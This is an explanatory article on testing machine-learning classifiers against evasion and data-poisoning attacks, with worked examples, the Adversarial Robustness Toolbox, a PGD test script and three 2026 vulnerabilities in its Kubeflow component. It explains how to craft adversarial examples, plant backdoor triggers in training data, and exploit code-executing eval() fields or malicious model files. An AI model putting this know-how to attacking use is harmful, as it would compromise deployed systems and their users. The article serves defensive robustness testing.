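# Testing Machine-Learning Classifiers Against Adversarial Inputs, and the Risk of Poisoned Training Data

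## How a classifier can be attacked before and after training

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. Much of it concerns classifiers, which are models that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter, for example, sorts mail into "spam" and "not spam". An attacker can make a classifier err in two main ways. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input without changing the model, for example by slightly changing the pixels of a photograph. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the model itself by adding or altering examples in its training data.

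The standard vocabulary for these attacks comes from voluntary guidelines that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) first issued in January 2024. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. It also covers attacks that extract private data from a model and attacks on chatbots, which are separate from making a classifier err.

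### How a classifier learns

In a small invented example, a scanner reads three pixels in a row across the top of a handwritten digit, and a classifier uses them to classify the digit as a 7 or a 1. Each pixel has a value between 0 (blank paper) and 1 (full ink). The top bar of a 7 covers all three pixels, while the stroke of a 1 mostly covers the middle one. For one strip in the training data, the input is the pixel values (0.8, 0.9, 0.6), and the label is "7", which a person assigned.

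The model has one weight per pixel for each class. Suppose it starts with (0.5, 0, 0.5) for the 7 and (0, 1, 0) for the 1. Multiplying each pixel by its weight and adding up the results gives a raw score for each class, called the logit, which is 0.7 for the 7 and 0.9 for the 1. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, which gives 2.01 / (2.01 + 2.46) = 0.45 for the 7 and 0.55 for the 1. The model picks the class with the larger probability, so at this point it mistakes the strip for a 1.

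The loss measures how wrong the model is. It is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Here the model gives the 7 a probability of 0.45, so the loss is −ln 0.45 = 0.80. The loss would be zero if that probability were 1, and it grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight. Each slope is how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. For this simple model, the slopes for the 7's weights are (0.45 − 1) times the pixel values, or (−0.44, −0.49, −0.33), and the slopes for the 1's weights are the same numbers with the signs reversed.

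Training moves each weight a small step against its slope. With a step size of 0.2, the weights become roughly (0.59, 0.10, 0.57) for the 7 and (−0.09, 0.90, −0.07) for the 1. The logits for the same strip are now 0.90 and 0.70, the probability of a 7 is 0.55, and the loss has dropped to 0.60. The model now classifies the strip correctly, but by a small margin. Real training works the same way, except that it repeats this step over thousands or millions of examples, and a neural network passes the pixels through many layers of weights to compute the logits.

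### Where the attacker steps in

A classifier is built by collecting data, labelling it, training and testing, and is then used on new inputs. Poisoning happens early in this process. Suppose someone gets the strip (0.8, 0.9, 0.6) into the training data with the label "1". The pixels and the training code are unchanged, but the gradient now points the other way, so the same training step lowers the probability of a 7 from 0.45 to 0.37 instead of raising it to 0.55.

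Attackers differ in how much of the training data they control. Some can set both an example and its label. Others can only submit examples that somebody else will label. For example, Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers who upload files to a threat-intelligence service, which labels them using antivirus signatures. Poisoning under that restriction is called clean-label poisoning, because every altered example still carries a label that looks correct. Their taxonomy also covers model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the model's parameters directly or inserts malicious code into a component that a supplier provides.

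Evasion happens after training, once the weights are fixed. The attacker controls only the input but can still use the gradient, because the slopes of the loss are as easy to compute for the pixels as for the weights. In the example, those slopes show that less ink at the two ends and more in the middle would raise the loss. So the attacker shifts the strip by (−0.2, +0.1, −0.2), which gives (0.6, 1.0, 0.4). The logits become 0.68 for the 7 and 0.82 for the 1. The altered strip is an adversarial example, because the model now classifies it as a 1 although the writer wrote a 7.

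A shift of that size would be visible. But a photograph has many thousands of pixels, and each contributes a little to the logits, so much smaller shifts per pixel can add up to the same effect.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker poisons the training data so that the model links a trigger, such as a small sticker, to a chosen class, and later presents an input that carries the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues note that this is the only kind of attack in the literature that requires control of both training and test data.

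### From spam filters to neural networks

Vassilev and colleagues trace evasion back to a 1988 paper by Kearns and Li, but in practice it began with spam. Early spam filters were linear classifiers like the one above, but they used words instead of pixels, and each word raised or lowered a message's score. Spammers could therefore add "good" words until the score fell below the threshold. At a spam conference in January 2004, John Graham-Cumming showed that a spammer could use one learning filter to find words that would get a message past another. Dalvi and colleagues published a study of adversarial examples against linear spam filters the same year, and Lowd and Meek did related work.

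In 2006 Perdisci and colleagues poisoned a system that wrote detection signatures for computer worms, feeding it fake network traffic so that it learned misleading signatures. In 2008 Nelson and colleagues poisoned a spam filter through its training mail.

In 2013, two groups independently found that gradients could be used to produce evasion attacks on non-linear classifiers, which many researchers had still hoped would resist attacks better than simpler ones. Biggio and colleagues attacked support vector machines (an older kind of classifier) and small neural networks that separated malicious inputs from benign ones. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make an image-recognition network assign it to a class they chose. They found that such changes could be tiny, and coined the term "adversarial example". By the end of 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues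 had a method that needed only a single gradient step, so producing adversarial examples in bulk took little computation.

### Threat models

Calling a classifier "robust" means little without a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and limits.

An evasion attack can aim for any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). Getting a classifier to mistake a stop sign for anything else is easier than getting it to see a 50 mph sign, since every targeted success is also an untargeted one. For poisoning, Vassilev and colleagues distinguish general damage, where the model gets worse on everything, from targeted poisoning, where it errs on a few inputs the attacker picked in advance, and from backdoors. General damage tends to lower ordinary accuracy figures, while the other two may barely change them.

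Attacks range from white-box to black-box, depending on how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and can compute its gradients. In NIST's definition, such an attacker also knows the training data and any defences. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs, which may be probabilities or just the final class. Such an attacker can still estimate gradients from the probabilities, or search along the boundary where the class changes. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model and create adversarial examples against it, which often work on the original model too.

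Very few real attackers have white-box access to a commercial system. Researchers still assume it because it is the worst case, and because a defence that works only while its details stay secret is weak.

The limit sets how much the attacker may change. For poisoning, it is usually a number or share of training examples. For evasion, it is a perturbation budget, often written epsilon, and the size of the perturbation is commonly measured with one of four norms. L0 is the number of pixels that change. L1 is the sum of the sizes of the changes, ignoring their signs. L2 is the straight-line length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L-infinity is the largest change to any single pixel. The table gives all four norms for the shift from the example and for another shift that lowers only the first pixel, by 0.5. Both shifts change the classifier's label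 from 7 to 1.

| Change to the three pixels | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.2, +0.1, −0.2) | 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| (−0.5, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two changes are the same size in L1 but quite different in the other norms. An L-infinity budget of 0.2 allows the first and forbids the second, while an L0 budget of one pixel does the reverse. Epsilons also can't be compared across norms. For example, shifting every pixel of a 28-by-28 image by 0.1 gives an L-infinity size of 0.1 and an L2 size of 2.8. A robustness figure without its norm is therefore close to useless.

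Researchers use norms as an imperfect proxy for whether a person would still give the input the same label. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees, for example, changes many pixels by a lot, but a person would still label it the same way. Norms make little sense for computer programs, since the altered file has to keep working. Real attackers also tend not to optimise their changes within a norm. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The study found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made by cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of optimisation. Norm budgets seem useful for comparing defences but poor at predicting what a fraudster will try.

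### Measuring an attack, and what a failed one leaves open

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a stated attack within a stated budget. Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended output. Suppose a model classifies 950 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack then makes it misclassify 380 of those. Clean accuracy is 95% and robust accuracy is 57%. The attack success rate is 40% if one counts only the 950 images the model originally got right, or 43% if one counts every image that ends up wrong out of all 1,000. Both conventions are defensible, but a report that uses both should note which one applies to each figure.

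A poisoning attack can go unnoticed if testers use the wrong measure. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) trained three simple models on 8,000 images of handwritten digits or of clothing, then retrained them on poisoned copies. Giving wrong labels to a random 20% of the digits cut the clean accuracy of logistic regression, a linear classifier, from 90.1% to 83.0%. The clean accuracy of a random forest, which averages many decision trees, fell only from 94.8% to 94.0%. For a backdoor attack, they stamped a small white square on some of the training images and relabelled these as class 0. At a 5% poisoning rate, the random forest's clean accuracy on digits stayed at about 95%, but it put every test digit from another class into class 0 when the digit carried the square. Across all their backdoor runs, the attack success rate,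 which is the share of stamped test images from other classes that the model put into class 0, was between 96.7% and 100%. The study is small, with one random seed and a conspicuous trigger, so the exact figures will not carry over to large networks. Even so, clean accuracy alone would not have revealed the backdoor.

Robust accuracy has a different weakness, because its measured value depends on the attack used. An attack is a search for an input that the model misclassifies, and a poor search can miss one that exists. In the digit example, a tester who allowed changes of up to 0.2 per pixel but only tried adding 0.1 to every pixel would find that the model still classified the image as a 7, and might report that it was robust to changes within that limit. The tester would have missed the shift (−0.2, +0.1, −0.2), which is within the limit and changes the classification. Measured robust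 accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and a better attack can lower it.

A search for adversarial examples can miss them if the tester allows too few steps or uses an attack that ignores the defence. It can also miss them because of gradient masking, where the model's gradients are flat or misleading, so gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist nearby. Vassilev and colleagues write that the field has a history of publishing defences that were tested against weak attackers and then broken by stronger attacks. They recommend adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular defence, and want the people who propose a defence to try to break it themselves.

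Showing that no attack exists requires a proof, which is easy for the three-pixel model. The gap between its two logits is 0.198, and shifting every pixel by up to epsilon can reduce that gap by at most 2.11 times epsilon, where 2.11 is the sum of the absolute differences between the two classes' weights. So no L-infinity change smaller than about 0.094 can change this strip's classification. Deep networks have no such short formula. Formal verification can provide proofs for some of them, but Vassilev and colleagues list its computational demands and failure to scale among the obstacles. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer, scales further, but it reduces accuracy somewhat and typically certifies only part of the test set. For most classifiers in use, the evidence of robustness is still a list of attacks that failed, so it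 is important to run strong attacks, whether hand-built or from a library such as the open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART).

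## The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and what it contains

ART is a Python library of ready-made attacks and defences, so a tester can run them on a model without writing each one from a research paper. Its code repository dates from March 2018, according to the software index ecosyste.ms, and IBM launched the project that April. For the first release, NewReleases' *ART 0.1.0* lists seven evasion attacks, four defences and an interface for a few kinds of neural network.

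IBM's engineers also reworked some attacks to make them practical. The Jacobian saliency map attack (JSMA), for example, originally searched every pair of pixel values for the best two to change. A 224 by 224 colour photograph has about 150,000 values, so about 11 billion pairs. IBM Research's *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0* explains that the best pair is the two values with the largest gradient components, so one pass over the values is enough.

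At that stage ART was still mainly for image recognition. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes the later version 1.0, which also supported random forests, gradient-boosted trees, support vector machines and logistic regression.

IBM then donated ART to LF AI, the Linux Foundation's body for open-source AI projects, which later became LF AI & Data. LF AI & Data dates the move to June 2020, though LF AI (2020) announced it on 22 September, after completing the legal formalities. In December 2021, LF AI & Data promoted ART to "Graduate" status, which it gives to mature, widely adopted projects. By then 343 people had contributed on GitHub, and Microsoft had built its own security-testing tool, Counterfit, on ART and similar libraries.

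### One interface for every model

A PyTorch neural network and a scikit-learn random forest store their parameters differently and have different interfaces. In ART, the tester wraps the model in an object called an estimator and passes the estimator to an attack. The attack calls the estimator's methods instead of the model's, so one implementation of an attack can work across several frameworks.

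Every wrapper has a method that returns predictions and one that trains the model. It also stores the range of valid input values, so that an attack can't push a pixel outside that range. The tester can also have the wrapper preprocess inputs, for example by subtracting the average pixel value and dividing by the standard deviation. Epsilon applies to the original pixels if the wrapper does this rescaling, but to the rescaled pixels if the tester does it before passing the images to ART. In the second case, with a standard deviation of 0.25, an epsilon of 0.03 allows a change of only 0.0075 in the original pixels. The wrapper can also hold a list of defences, which it applies in order before passing the input to the model.

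Attacks differ in how much they need from the wrapper. Nicolae and colleagues define a basic wrapper class that is sufficient for black-box attacks, such as Square Attack, which uses the predicted probabilities, and HopSkipJump, which needs only the predicted class. ART can also wrap an ordinary Python function that returns predictions, so the model can run on someone else's server.

White-box attacks need a wrapper that can also compute gradients. For the three-pixel strip, after the training step, the wrapper would return the slopes (−0.30, 0.36, −0.28). An attack can use the sign of each slope to choose whether to raise or lower that pixel. Neural networks and logistic regression both provide such slopes.

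A random forest gives a gradient attack no slope to follow, because each of its trees sorts inputs by yes-or-no questions. Suppose a tree classifies a three-pixel strip as a 7 if the first pixel is above 0.5 and the third is above 0.45, and as a 1 otherwise. For the strip (0.8, 0.9, 0.6), moving any pixel by 0.01 doesn't change the classification, so every slope is zero. Yet lowering the third pixel by 0.15 changes the classification from 7 to 1.

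An attacker who can read the tree finds that threshold immediately, and ART's Decision Tree Attack exploits the structure of a single tree to do this. A forest is harder to attack because enough trees' votes must change at the same time. Black-box attacks are the usual choice, but some suit forests poorly. Zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO) estimates gradients by making tiny changes to the input and comparing the outputs, but such changes usually leave a forest's output unchanged. HopSkipJump is a better fit because it starts from an input that the model already misclassifies and moves it towards the original. A tester who runs only gradient attacks against a forest could easily mistake their failure for robustness.

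### Attacks, defences and metrics

ART covers four threats. The definitions in the table come from IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, and the coverage comes from the ART documentation index as of June 2026.

| Threat | What the attacker does | What ART's documentation lists |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Changes the input to alter the model's behaviour | 56 attack entries |
| Poisoning | Changes the training data to control the model | One attack module, plus modules for detecting poison and adapting a poisoned model |
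| Extraction | Steals a model by sending it queries | One attack module |
| Inference | Attacks the privacy of the training data | Four attack modules: attribute inference, membership inference, model inversion and reconstruction |

The 56 evasion entries include separate versions of the same attack for different frameworks, and counting those once leaves 47. The attacks include printed patches, altered speech recordings and modified malware, as well as small changes to photographs. A 2024 copy of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) project site gave only 39 attack modules across all four threats, so a count of ART's attacks is hard to interpret without a date and a counting rule.

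An attack in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) may also differ from the standard version of the same name. AutoAttack, for example, is a set of attacks that many researchers use as a common test. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) lists its four members as APGD-CE, APGD-DLR, FAB and Square Attack. ART's *art.attacks.evasion* reference gives the default set as PGD, the two APGD attacks, DeepFool and Square Attack, without FAB. ART's default perturbation budget for AutoAttack is 0.3 in L-infinity, almost ten times the 8/255 (about 0.03) that is standard for CIFAR-10, a common set of small colour images. A tester should therefore set the budget explicitly and report which attacks ran.

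ART sorts its defences into five kinds. Preprocessors alter the input, for example by compressing it as a JPEG, and postprocessors alter the output. Trainers change how the model learns, mostly through adversarial training, in which the model trains on adversarial examples. Transformers turn an existing model into a new one, and detectors flag suspicious inputs or training data. A defence's inclusion in ART is not evidence that it works against a strong attacker.

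The metrics measure how easily a model's output changes. Empirical robustness, for instance, divides the size of the perturbation that a chosen attack needed by the size of the input, then averages this ratio over the inputs. The L2 size of the shift (−0.2, +0.1, −0.2) is 0.3 and that of the original strip is 1.35, so that strip would contribute 0.22 to the average. As with robust accuracy, a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is. ART also includes CLEVER, which estimates how large a perturbation must be before any attack could succeed, and a method that verifies robustness for ensembles of decision trees.

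### Upkeep and the latest release

Version 1.20.0 added support for v8 and later of YOLO, a family of models that locate objects in images. It also added the GREAT Score, a robustness metric that uses generative models. According to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*, the developers removed support for TensorFlow 1 and MXNet, two older machine-learning frameworks, along with the tools and attacks that existed only for them. The documentation index still lists both frameworks, but someone with a model built in either one needs an earlier release.

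Version 1.20.1 followed on 7 July 2025 and was still the newest version in June 2026, according to pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*. OpenTrain checked the repository on 9 June 2026 and dated the last code change to 12 December 2025. ART therefore seems to be maintained only slowly, and users will probably have to add any attack published since mid-2025 themselves.

People still use the library a lot. pepy.tech counted 27,716 downloads in 30 days, although that total includes automated test systems, which may download the same package repeatedly. About 37% of downloads over the preceding quarter were of versions older than 1.20.1. The Linux Foundation's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* page, which has no clear date, gives the project a health score of 43 out of 65, or "Fair". Slow development lowers the score. The page also lists three active maintainers who can approve changes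 and a median response time of 30 days.

### Three vulnerabilities in the Kubeflow component

ART's slow upkeep became a security problem in May 2026, when three vulnerabilities were published that affect versions up to and including 1.20.1, the newest release. All three are in its component for Kubeflow, a platform for running machine-learning jobs as automated pipelines.

- **CVE-2026-31228.** A function that evaluates PyTorch models takes the names of a loss function and an optimiser as text and passes them to Python's `eval()`, which runs text as code. NIST's *CVE-2026-31228 Detail* (2026) warns that an attacker can put arbitrary code in either field and take over the system.
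- **CVE-2026-31229.** The component loads model files without restricting them to plain weights. Such a file can contain Python objects that run code on loading. NIST's *CVE-2026-31229 Detail* (2026) describes two routes: uploading a malicious file to storage that the pipeline reads, or changing the `model_id` setting to point to one.
- **CVE-2026-31230.** A script passes two command-line arguments, the range and the shape of the inputs, to `eval()`. Rapid7 notes that an attacker can exploit this remotely if they control those arguments, for instance through the pipeline's configuration.

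NIST published the records for the first two on 12 May 2026 but did not assign its own severity scores. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-31228* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives that flaw 9.8 out of 10, and releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* shows the same score for all three. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-31228 adversarial-robustness-toolbox* (2026) rates that flaw "high" rather than critical. Neither NIST record names a fixed version, and Red Hat's entry listed none when it was last updated on 22 June.

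The 9.8 score is based on an attacker who can reach the system over a network without an account. How realistic that is depends on the pipeline. An organisation is exposed if it runs ART's Kubeflow component and lets outsiders, or staff it doesn't fully trust, supply model files or settings. Someone who imports ART into their own script to attack their own model doesn't run the vulnerable code. But security teams often test models from other people, and a malicious supplier could use the test to break in. Without a fixed release, the safest course is to leave the component out of any pipeline that accepts outside input.

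### Other toolkits

Three other well-known libraries concentrate on evasion, while ART also covers the other threats and a wide range of defences. Foolbox produces adversarial examples for neural networks in PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX. Torchattacks works only with PyTorch, and its attacks take the model directly, so a tester with a PyTorch image classifier has less to set up. CleverHans is one of the older libraries. The *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* documents a version in which calling an attack sets up a computation that the tester then has to run to get the adversarial example, whereas ART's attacks take and return arrays. ART makes most sense for a team that has several kinds of model or also wants to test for poisoning and privacy leaks.

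Auto-ART, which the independent researcher Talluri presented in a single-author preprint in April 2026, tries to automate more of the judgement. It includes over 50 attacks and 28 defence modules, screens models for gradient masking before running compute-heavy attacks, and reports the worst result across several norms and other kinds of change. Talluri reports that 92% of the configurations the screen flagged did have gradient masking. That figure doesn't show how many masked models the screen missed, which matters more to someone relying on it.

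He also reports that a quick score called the Robustness Diagnostic Index ranks models much as the full AutoAttack does, with a rank correlation of at least 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement). Yet in his literature review, he rates the paper behind the index as the weakest in method of the peer-reviewed sources, because it covers tests on convolutional networks only. Until others repeat the tests, Auto-ART's quick screen looks useful for deciding what to test first, but not for declaring a model safe.

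### What European law asks for

Auto-ART also maps its results to the European Union's AI Act, which makes such tests relevant to legal compliance. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level. Where appropriate, their security measures must prevent, detect and respond to manipulation of the training data (which the Act calls data poisoning), manipulation of pre-trained components, inputs designed to make a model err, and attacks on confidentiality.

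These categories match ART's four threats fairly closely. But Article 15 sets no minimum robust accuracy and doesn't specify a norm, budget or attack, so a provider can't show compliance just by running a library and reporting a score. Panfili and colleagues, whom Talluri cites, examined how the article's terms relate to those of machine-learning research and found legal difficulties in turning the article into technical standards.

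The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, gave providers more time to prepare for the high-risk duties. It postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

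## Testing an image classifier step by step

Neither European law nor ART specifies a norm, a budget or an attack, so the tester has to choose them. Suppose a company has a neural network that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes, as in the CIFAR-10 benchmark, and wants to test how well the network resists evasion. A sensible first threat model is a white-box attacker who wants any wrong answer and may change each colour value by at most 8/255. Image files usually store colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so this L-infinity budget allows a shift of up to eight levels, which is hard to notice in a photograph.

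### The whole test in one script

The script below wraps the network in ART, measures clean accuracy and attacks the test images at four budgets. The attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps along the gradient.

```python
import numpy as np
import torch
from art.attacks.evasion import ProjectedGradientDescent
from art.estimators.classification import PyTorchClassifier

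classifier = PyTorchClassifier(
    model=model,
    loss=torch.nn.CrossEntropyLoss(),
    input_shape=(3, 32, 32),
    nb_classes=10,
    clip_values=(0.0, 1.0),
    preprocessing=(0.5, 0.25),
)

clean_ok = classifier.predict(x_test).argmax(axis=1) == y_test
print("clean accuracy:", clean_ok.mean())

for eps in [2/255, 4/255, 8/255, 16/255]:
    attack = ProjectedGradientDescent(
        classifier, norm=np.inf, eps=eps, eps_step=eps/4,
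        max_iter=50, num_random_init=5,
    )
    x_adv = attack.generate(x=x_test)
    assert np.abs(x_adv - x_test).max() <= eps + 1e-5
    robust_ok = clean_ok & (classifier.predict(x_adv).argmax(axis=1) == y_test)
    print(eps, "robust accuracy:", robust_ok.mean())
```

The tester supplies `model` (a trained PyTorch network that returns logits), `x_test` (an array of images with values between 0 and 1) and `y_test` (the correct class numbers). `clip_values` sets the valid pixel range, and `preprocessing` rescales each pixel, here by subtracting 0.5 and then dividing by 0.25. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documentation on classifiers gives the order of these two numbers. `predict` returns one row per image and one column per class, and `argmax` picks the class with the highest value.

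The `assert` line stops the script if any pixel changed by more than the budget. It adds almost no running time and catches several of the set-up errors described later.

The script counts an image as robust only if the network classifies it correctly both before and after the attack. `generate` receives no labels, so it pushes each image away from the class the network predicted. If that prediction was wrong, the push can lead the network to the right class. In the earlier example, the network classified 950 of 1,000 images correctly before the attack and got 380 of those wrong after it, so robust accuracy was 57%. If the attack also corrected 10 of the other 50, a script that checked only the predictions after the attack would print 58%.

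The number of test images also limits the precision of the result. ART's *huggingface notebook.ipynb* measures clean accuracy on 100 images to keep the demonstration quick. With 100 images, a robust accuracy of 57% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, which is too wide to distinguish most pairs of models. With 1,000 images, the margin is about three points.

### The fast gradient sign method by hand

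PGD grew out of a simpler attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). The formula for an untargeted L-infinity attack is

x_adv = clip(x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)))

where L is the loss, y is the class to move away from, and ∇L is the list of the loss's slopes, one per pixel. The attacker works out the slopes, keeps only their signs, moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss, and clips the result to the valid range. For a targeted attack, y is the class the attacker wants and the plus becomes a minus, so that the loss for that class falls.

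A classifier with four inputs and two classes is small enough to attack by hand. It multiplies the inputs by the weights (2, −3, 1, 1.5) and adds the results, with no constant term. A positive score means class A and a negative one means class B. The example (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.3) belongs to class A.

The score is 1.2 − 1.2 + 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−score), turns this into a probability of 0.72 for class A. This function is the same as a two-class softmax with one logit set to zero. The slope of the loss with respect to each input is (0.72 − 1) times that input's weight, which gives about (−0.56, 0.84, −0.28, −0.42). The signs are (−, +, −, −), so FGSM lowers the first, third and fourth inputs and raises the second.

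| Epsilon | Altered input | Score | Probability of class A | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.60, 0.40, 0.50, 0.30) | 0.95 | 0.72 | A (correct) |
| 0.10 | (0.50, 0.50, 0.40, 0.20) | 0.20 | 0.55 | A (correct) |
| 0.15 | (0.45, 0.55, 0.35, 0.15) | −0.175 | 0.46 | B (wrong) |

Each unit of epsilon lowers the score by the sum of the absolute weights, 2 + 3 + 1 + 1.5 = 7.5, so the prediction changes once epsilon passes 0.95/7.5, or about 0.127. For a linear score, no other L-infinity change of the same size lowers it more, because FGSM moves every input value as far as the budget allows in the worst direction. A failed FGSM attack at 0.10 therefore proves that this classifier is robust to changes of that size at this point. The same result would not prove that a neural network is robust, because its slopes change from place to place.

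The best change depends on the norm. With an L2 budget, the attacker should move each input in proportion to its weight, and the smallest change that reaches the boundary has a length of 0.95/4.03 = 0.236, where 4.03 is the L2 length of the weights. With an L1 budget, the attacker should change only the second input, which has the largest weight, and a change of 0.95/3 = 0.317 is enough to reach the boundary.

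ART's fast gradient method covers all three norms. For L1 and L2, Nicolae and colleagues give a formula that divides the gradient by its own norm and multiplies by epsilon. That is the best step for L2 on a linear score, but for L1 it spreads the change over every input and would need a budget of 0.438 instead of 0.317. Their targeted formula for these two norms also lacks its minus sign, so copying it pushes the image away from the target class. ART's developers later corrected how PGD scales gradients for norms other than L2 and L-infinity, according to *ART 1.18.0* from Trusted-AI, the GitHub organisation that hosts ART. L1 results from earlier versions are worth running again.

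### Why more pixels make a small change go further

An epsilon of 0.127 is a shift of about 32 levels on a 0-to-255 scale, which is large enough for anyone to see. Attacks on photographs succeed with shifts of only a few levels, in large part because photographs have so many input values.

*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes Goodfellow and colleagues' argument. If an attacker adds a change η to the input x of a linear model with weights w, the score shifts by w · η. Under an L-infinity budget, where no entry of η can exceed ε in size, the attacker gets the largest shift by setting η to ε times the signs of the weights. That shift equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which grows as the input gains dimensions, while the L-infinity size of η stays at ε.

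The hand-worked classifier has an average absolute weight of 1.875. Suppose a larger model has the same average but takes 3,072 inputs, the number of colour values in a 32 by 32 image. Its absolute weights sum to 5,760. If its score on the clean image were still 0.95, an epsilon of 0.000165 would change the prediction.

A larger model would usually produce a larger score too, so that figure overstates the effect. If the pixels push the score up and down roughly at random, their contributions mostly cancel, and the score grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. With 768 times as many inputs, the score would be about 28 times as large, or roughly 26. Dividing that by the weight sum of 5,760 gives a threshold of about 0.0046, just over one level out of 255. But if every pixel in the clean image pushed the score the same way, the score would grow as fast as the sum of the weights,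 and the threshold would stay at 0.127. A small epsilon becomes more effective with more inputs because the attacker's changes all push the score in the same direction, while the contributions of the clean pixels partly cancel.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen to them. They showed that an imperceptibly small FGSM change could alter the label that GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, gave a photograph. In another test, a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial examples, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

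Later measurements count against the strict form of this explanation. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning the input space divides into many small regions and the output is exactly linear within each. If the explanation held exactly, an image and its FGSM version would lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie in different regions, and that a line in the FGSM direction crosses significantly more boundaries than a line in a random direction.

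This seems to refute the linearity assumption, but FGSM still works because it only requires the loss to be higher at the end of the step than at the start. The number of inputs explains why tiny changes can be enough in a nearly linear model, but it is probably only part of the explanation for deep networks.

### Many small steps, from several starting points

A single step works well only if the slopes at the original image still hold where the step ends. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the network's error rate on FGSM examples was around 63–69% for epsilon from 2 to 32 levels. Raising epsilon sixteenfold made little difference, which suggests that the original slopes were a poor guide for the longer steps.

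Two invented images show how this happens. In each, the attacker may change one pixel, which starts at 0.50, by up to 0.20. The table gives the correct class's score minus the other class's score, so the classifier is wrong wherever the number is negative.

| Pixel value | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
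| Image B | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

For image A, the score falls as the pixel rises from 0.50, so FGSM raises the pixel by the full 0.20, to 0.70, where the classifier is right again. The attack misses the adversarial examples at 0.60 and 0.65, and would have succeeded with half the budget.

The basic iterative method (BIM) repairs this by taking small steps and working out the slopes again after each one:

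x(t+1) = clip(x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t), y)))

α is the step size, x(0) is the original image, and the clipping now keeps every pixel within ε of its original value as well as within the valid range. With a step size of 0.05, BIM moves image A's pixel to 0.55 and then to 0.60, where the classifier mislabels the image.

BIM fails on image B. The score again falls as the pixel rises, so the attack raises the pixel from 0.50 to 0.60. It then alternates between 0.60 and 0.65, because the slope changes sign between them. The adversarial examples are below 0.40, and to reach them the attack would have to cross the score's peak at 0.45.

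PGD with random starts fixes this. It begins at a random point within the budget instead of at the original image, and it repeats the whole search from several such points. For image B, a search that starts below 0.45 reaches the adversarial examples. The allowed range runs from 0.30 to 0.70, so a single random start lands below 0.45 about 37% of the time. With five starts, as in the script, at least one does so about 90% of the time, and with ten, about 99% of the time. A network with thousands of pixels has far more complicated ups and downs, and nobody can work out these odds in advance.

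"Projected" refers to the step that brings the image back within the budget. For L-infinity, this means clipping each pixel's change to between −ε and ε. For L2, if the change is longer than ε, the attack shrinks all of it by the same factor so that its length is ε.

Nicolae and colleagues say the main difference between PGD and BIM is projection, but they also describe BIM as projecting after each step. In ART, the difference is that BIM always uses the L-infinity norm and has no random start. According to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox reference on evasion attacks, ART's PGD sets `num_random_init` to 0 by default, so the attack starts at the original image. A tester who keeps this default and uses the L-infinity norm is therefore running BIM. PGD in torchattacks uses a random start by default.

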